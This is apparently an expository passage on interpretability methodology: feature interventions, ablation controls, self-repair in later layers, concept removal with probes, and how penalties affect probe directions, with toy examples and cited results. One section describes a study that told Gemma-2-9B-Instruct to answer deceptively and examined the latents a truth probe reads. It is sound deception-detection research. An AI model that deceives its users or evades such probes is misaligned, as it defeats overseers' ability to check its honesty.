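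Replacing a feature's value with the one it takes on another input keeps the value realistic. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, do this with pairs of sentence openings such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", which differ in one property. If m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", the effect of a feature is

m(first opening, with the feature set to its value on the second) − m(first opening).

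A useful comparison is to swap in the value from another singular opening, such as "The doctor". Any effect of that swap comes from differences other than number.

Shifting a feature adds the difference between its averages for two classes, such as past-tense and present-tense verbs. This can change one answer into another rather than only damaging the output. An equally large shift in a random direction serves as a control. The researcher should also check that unrelated behaviour stays the same. For example, the verb's tense should change but not its meaning.

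Removing a direction deletes one weighted sum of the features, usually the one a probe computes. If h is the list of activations and u is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations are h − (u·h)·u. Removing the same number of random directions provides a comparison.

In Example A, suppose a hidden layer holds copies of x1 and x2, the output copies the first, and both sensors read 1.

| Change | Output if applied to x1 | Output if applied to x2 |
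|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Set to the average | 0 | 1 |
| Replace with the value from an input where both read −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Shift down by 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Remove its direction | 0 | 1 |

No change to x2 affects the output, although x2 alone explains 90% of the output's variance.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) shows how much the comparison with random shifts can matter. Xun trained probes on Pythia models of six sizes, at eight stages of training each, and the probes separated the classes almost perfectly even at the earliest stage. Xun then shifted the activations along each probe's direction. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, the effect was within the range produced by equally large random shifts. In the other five, the shift made the answers worse in four and better in one. The one improvement is weak evidence, because chance alone would put about two of the 48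 outside that range. The models might still use the same property along some other direction.

### When one feature can stand in for another

Suppose a network outputs the larger of two sensor readings, max(x1, x2). It uses both sensors, but when their readings are nearly identical, either can replace the other. The table compares this network with the one in Example A on an input with readings of 2.0 and 1.9. Removing a reading means setting it to its average, 0.

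| Readings removed | Output of max(x1, x2) | Output in Example A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| x1 | 1.9 | 0 |
| x2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Removing either reading alone changes the maximum by at most 0.1, so testing the sensors one at a time would miss both, as with the two detectors in the first section. Removing both lowers the maximum by 2.0, but this doesn't show that the network uses both readings, because the same test lowers the output of Example A by 2.0, and that network uses only one. We can distinguish the two networks by removing x1 first and then x2. The second removal lowers the maximum from 1.9 to 0 but leaves the output of Example A at 0. So we need to test each feature with the others intact, and again with its likely substitutes removed.

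The result also depends on the input. With readings of −2.0 and −1.9, setting either one to 0 raises the maximum from −1.9 to 0, so testing one feature at a time shows that the network uses both. This can't happen with neurons that are never negative.

Fifty selected neurons have 1,225 pairs and about 10^15 subsets, so nobody can test every combination. Marks and colleagues instead test a whole set C at once with two scores. The first is

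faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m(C) is the average result with every feature outside C set to its average, m(∅) is the result with all features set to their averages, and m(M) is the result for the intact model. A good set scores near 1. The other score, completeness, applies the same formula to the features outside C, and it should be near 0. (This is unrelated to the completeness of attributions.)

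On the input above, the set containing only x1 has a faithfulness of 1 for the maximum. Its completeness score is 0.95 because x2 can produce nearly the same output without x1. Adding x2 to the set brings the completeness score to 0. In Example A, however, the set of both sensors also gets a perfect faithfulness of 1 and completeness score of 0, even though x2 is unnecessary. These scores can therefore show that a set is missing a used feature, but not that it includes an unused one.

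Marks and colleagues applied the scores to the choice between singular and plural verbs. In Pythia-70M, about 100 latents and SAE error terms explained most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for nearly perfect scores in Llama-3.1-8B, a model more than 100 times larger. They counted the neurons inside each feed-forward layer instead of the coordinates of its output, and they used a different attribution method to choose them. The number of features a model seems to need therefore depends heavily on which candidates the researcher considers and how the candidates are ranked.

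### Combinations that never occur

Changing only one of two correlated features can create a combination that never occurs naturally, even if the new value comes from a real input. Replacing both readings with a pair from another real input keeps the combination realistic, but then we can't tell which sensor caused the effect. No test can avoid this problem completely, because separating two near-copies requires them to differ. A researcher can limit it by changing x1 by no more than the sensors normally differ, about 0.3 here, or by choosing inputs on which they already disagree. The effects will be smaller, so the test will need more inputs if the output is noisy.

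### Compensation by later layers

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that disabling one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same for single attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. They compared how much a head's output directly adds to the model's score for the correct next word with how much that score falls when they replace the output. If the head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

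The amount of repair varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the total activation vector, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains, including the other evidence for the correct word.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation can occur without anything switching on. Suppose a neuron adds x1 to the output and a later neuron always subtracts 0.6·x1, so the output is 0.4·x1. Changing x1 from 1 to 0 lowers the output by only 0.4, because the amount the later neuron subtracts also falls from 0.6 to 0. To measure the full direct effect of 1, the researcher would have to hold the later neuron at its original value.

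They tested this idea on four chat models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues moved these main neurons in steps from their normal value, through the midpoint between a true statement and its false partner, to the partner's value. They tracked 81 later neurons and directions, and 68 of them changed their contribution to the answer roughly in proportion to the size of the change. Of these, 52 worked against the main neurons and 16 worked with them. Straight lines fitted at three steps predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91. A component that switched on only after damage would have produced a bend. (The researchers chose the candidates by whether they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not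 be typical.)

Zeroing a feature, replacing it with its average and swapping it may be changes of different sizes along one scale. If so, part of any disagreement between the tests comes from the difference in size, and testing several sizes would show how much. In the models with two main neurons, small changes to both at once also moved the later neurons by more than the sum of the separate effects, so joint tests matter for small changes too.

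### Which rankings find neurons that the model uses?

Antverg and Belinkov used interventions to compare three ways of ranking neurons that also appeared in Fan and colleagues' comparison. The linear ranking uses a classifier's average absolute weights, the Gaussian ranking uses the normal-distribution method, and Probeless uses differences between class averages, with no classifier. They recorded activations from three layers of multilingual BERT for 13 grammatical attributes, such as gender and tense, in nine languages. This gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, each with 768 neurons to rank.

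Researchers had usually judged a ranking by the accuracy, on the top neurons, of the classifier that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov point out that this mixes the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier, so they tested the linear and Gaussian classifiers on every ranking, along with reversed and random versions. In just under half of the 156 combinations, every ranking beat a random one and every reversed ranking did worse, as one would hope. In the rest, one classifier could do better with random or reversed neurons than the other did with its top-ranked ones. The Gaussian classifier was often more accurate partly because it memorised individual words. With small sets of neurons, the linear classifier did better on the Gaussian ranking than on its own.

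They then changed the top-ranked neurons inside the model, using English, Spanish and French. Setting neurons to zero did very little. They could usually zero about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, without affecting the predicted words. When errors did appear, they were mostly common words or punctuation, and sometimes zeroing the lowest-ranked neurons worked better than zeroing the highest. Shifting worked much better. For each selected neuron, they added

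α × (average for the new label − average for the old label),

where α falls from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest. They counted a change as targeted if the model predicted the same word with a different value of the attribute, such as the feminine form instead of the masculine. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons of the Probeless ranking produced targeted changes for 37% of words and errors of any kind for 49%. Zeroing the same 50 produced no targeted changes and 1% errors.

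The next table gives the share of targeted changes for Spanish gender at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons shifted in brackets.

| Layer | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Probeless had the highest share in 19 of the 24 combinations they tested this way, and the linear ranking in the other five. Probeless had a smaller advantage in XLM-R, another multilingual model, where it came first in 11 combinations, the linear ranking in eight, and the two tied in five. The Gaussian ranking never came first in either model, although its classifier had often been the most accurate.

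This is good evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to which neurons a model uses, but the comparison favours Probeless. The intervention shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class averages, and Probeless selects the neurons with the largest differences, so its neurons move further than those chosen by the other rankings. That may be why it also caused more errors unrelated to the attribute. Rescaling the shifts to the same total length would have made the test fairer.

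The results also don't show whether the elastic net finds neurons the model uses. Antverg and Belinkov don't name the linear probe's penalty, but it was probably an elastic net, because they took the probe's settings from Durrani and colleagues, who used one. However, they changed the rule that turns weights into a ranking, and they tested only one setting. Without a comparison between penalties, we don't know whether the linear ranking did worse because of its squared penalty, because of its absolute penalty, or because any ranking based on classifier weights would have.

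### Latents that a truth probe reads

Tiwari and colleagues ran a similar comparison with SAE latents in September 2026. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively and studied a probe direction that separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. They ranked the 16,384 latents twice, once by how closely each latent's direction matched the probe's weights and once by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the latent would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False".

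The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 latents, though chance alone would give fewer than one. The researchers then removed sets of latents and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing latents near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers with 16 latents and 27% with 54. Removing latents that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals hadn't simply broken it.

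The gap is narrower when every set has 16 latents and the results are averages over five runs:

| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by a sparse mask | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Closest to the probe's weights | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the latents closest to the probe's weights changed the probe's reading more than removing the shared latents did, but flipped half as many answers. Size doesn't explain why the shared latents flipped more answers, since removing them took away 5.7% of the activation vector's length, compared with 13.9% for the latents closest to the probe's weights.

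The comparison with random latents is less informative than the one with probe-only latents, because most SAE latents are inactive on any given input and removing them does nothing. When the researchers chose the latents on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the effects were closer, at 12.2% against 8.5% for the probe-only latents. Both figures are well above the 1% for random latents, so the model seems to use some of the probe-only latents too.

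Removing more latents did not always have a larger effect. With shared latents, the flip rate rose to 31% at 96 latents and then fell to 10% at 126, because the last 30 pushed the answer the other way. A joint test of all 126 would have made the set look much less important than it is.

The sparse mask is the study's closest method to a lasso. It gives each latent a weight between 0 and 1 and is fitted to reproduce the probe's output, with a penalty on the sum of the weights. Unlike the comparison of directions, it accounts for how active each latent is. Only three of the mask's top 16 latents were among the 16 closest to the probe's weights. Yet removing those 16 mask latents flipped nearly as many answers as removing the probe's entire direction, which flipped 18.1%. So a sparse selection can find latents that the model uses, although this one started from a direction that already affected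 the answers, and the study didn't try other penalties.

### Removing a concept with a probe

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test whether a model uses a property by removing everything that linear probes can find about it. They train a probe, remove the directions it relies on, train another on what is left, and repeat this until the probes do no better than always guessing the most common label. They then check whether BERT still predicts words correctly. Before any removal, BERT got about 94% right, because in this test its input included the word it had to predict.

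| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could find the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did no harm. Removing information about parts of speech did far more damage than removing the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations are also important, but the evidence is weaker, since removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. The results also depended on the behaviour tested. Removing information about the ends of phrases did not lower BERT's accuracy when the words were visible,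 but when BERT had to guess hidden words, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for random directions.

Correlated features make this kind of removal hard to interpret. Suppose we ask whether the network in Example A uses information about wear, which depends only on x2. With enough data, an unpenalised probe puts weight only on x2, and removing x2 leaves the output unchanged, which is the correct result. But x1 still explains 45% of the variance in wear, so the procedure continues and removes x1 as well. This makes the output constant, so the network appears to depend on wear. In a layer with hundreds of other neurons, removing two random directions would have almost no effect, so the random comparison would not reveal the mistake.

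Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that the first probe can already be wrong, even when the concept's own features predict it perfectly. They study classifiers that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest example. Suppose one feature, g, encodes gender and another, p, encodes profession:

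- For most people, p and g are both 1 or both −1.
- For a few, they disagree, with p = 1 and g = −3, or p = −1 and g = 3.

The sign of g always gives the right gender. A probe that uses only g has a margin of 1, but one that weights p and g equally also makes no mistakes and has a margin of √2, so training favors it. Removing that probe's direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0). A classifier that used only profession can then no longer tell most people's professions apart, and a researcher might conclude that it used gender.

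Kumar and colleagues found the same with real models. They trained classifiers that couldn't use a particular concept, such as the presence of negation words in a test of whether two sentences contradict each other. Removing the concept should then have had no effect, but the contradiction classifier eventually fell to chance accuracy whenever the concept was correlated with the task in the data used for removal. Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem, and in one synthetic dataset it left a classifier that relied on the concept more than before.

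Elazar and colleagues check whether they removed too much by giving the model the true labels for the removed property, retraining the layers above, and seeing whether performance recovers. It recovered for parts of speech but not fully for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information. This control would help in the wear example, because knowing the wear would restore x1 only partly. But the control becomes less useful as the correlation gets stronger. If gender predicts profession for 95% of people, giving gender back restores nearly all of a profession classifier's accuracy, even if the classifier never used gender.

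Alternatively, people can choose which latents to remove. Marks and colleagues trained a profession classifier on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, so no probe could have distinguished the two labels. They then removed the SAE latents that a person judged irrelevant to the task, which improved the classifier's performance on other data. The method depends on the SAE having separate latents for gender and profession.

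### Does regularisation help a probe find what the model uses?

The penalty can change most of the features a probe seems to read. Tiwari and colleagues also tried a logistic-regression probe and compared its 30 most important latents with and without a penalty. The two lists shared 23 latents with a weak penalty, 18 with a stronger one and only four with the strongest, while training accuracy stayed at 98% or above. They left this probe out of their main analysis because its top latents depended so much on the penalty. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested which penalty strength gives a direction that the network uses.

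#### Why least squares favours quiet directions

Their explanation starts by describing the activations in terms of principal components, which are perpendicular directions whose values are uncorrelated across the data. Ridge regression, with its squared penalty, then sets the weight of each direction separately:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where λ is the penalty and n is the number of examples. Least squares is the case λ = 0.

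Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. The first explains 25% of the target's variance and the second explains 1%, but least squares gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second. A ridge penalty with λ/n = 0.01 changes the weights to 0.495 and 0.099.

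A large model has many quiet directions, and these can have small covariances by chance. A probe can also benefit from a quiet direction that carries real information, even if the network never uses that direction.

#### The two tests

The first test used a small transformer trained to predict symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each state, so the researchers used those probabilities as the probes' target. They could calculate the correct output for any target value. They fitted the probes on every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, which removed sampling error.

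The second test used Llama-2-7B and the birth years of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. The probe read 4,096 activations in layer 8. To test the probe's direction, the researchers took the activations for one person, replaced the component along that direction with the same component from another person's activations, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to the second person's.

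In both tests, they compared least squares with ridge regression over a range of penalties and kept the ridge probe whose interventions worked best. They used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which finds directions by directly optimising the results of interventions, as the reference. "Intervention error" below is the mean squared gap between the output after an intervention and the output it should have produced. The last column gives the angle to the DAS result, where 90° means unrelated.

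| Test | Method | Probe error | Intervention error | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
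| | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

Least squares predicted the target best but was useless for intervention. On Llama, its intervention error was 13.7, the same as leaving the activations unchanged, while the best ridge probe roughly halved that error. As the penalty grew, intervention error first fell and then rose.

This is partly because the interventions differ in size. In Llama, the standard deviation is about 0.14 along the least-squares direction and 2.0 along the ridge direction, so swapping two people's values along the least-squares direction changes the activations much less. Emneby and colleagues deliberately used only naturally occurring values, because larger changes might trigger behaviour that the network never normally shows. Their result therefore means that ordinary variation along the least-squares direction has no effect on the output, which is what matters for whether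 the network uses that direction in normal operation.

Choosing the penalty by accuracy on new data would have helped in only one of the tests. On Llama, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on people outside its training data, while the ridge probe's error barely changed. On the small transformer, least squares predicted new sequences about ten times better than ridge, even though its direction was useless for intervention. The researchers therefore recommend choosing the penalty by how well the probe's direction works for intervention.

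#### What this supports

The experiments support ridge-like shrinkage over no penalty. They don't address sparsity, because Emneby and colleagues didn't test the lasso or the elastic net. The elastic net's squared penalty should suppress quiet directions in the same way, and a lasso might also discourage the very large weights that quiet directions need, but this would need testing. The study also covers only one language model and regression on numerical targets, while most probes are classifiers.

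Ridge regression helps when the network doesn't use the quiet directions. But in Example A the quiet direction is the difference between the sensors, and ridge regression suppresses it and so gives weight to the unused x2, as the elastic net did.

A direction can also pass this kind of intervention test without showing which features the network uses. Suppose a strong ridge penalty gives the two sensors in Example A equal weight. Swapping the component along that direction from one input to another changes both readings by the average of their two differences. Because the readings are so similar, the output changes almost exactly as it should, and the intervention error is 97.5% lower than with no intervention. Yet half of the direction's weight is on a sensor that the network doesn't use. Changing the sensors one at a time shows that all of the effect comes from x1.
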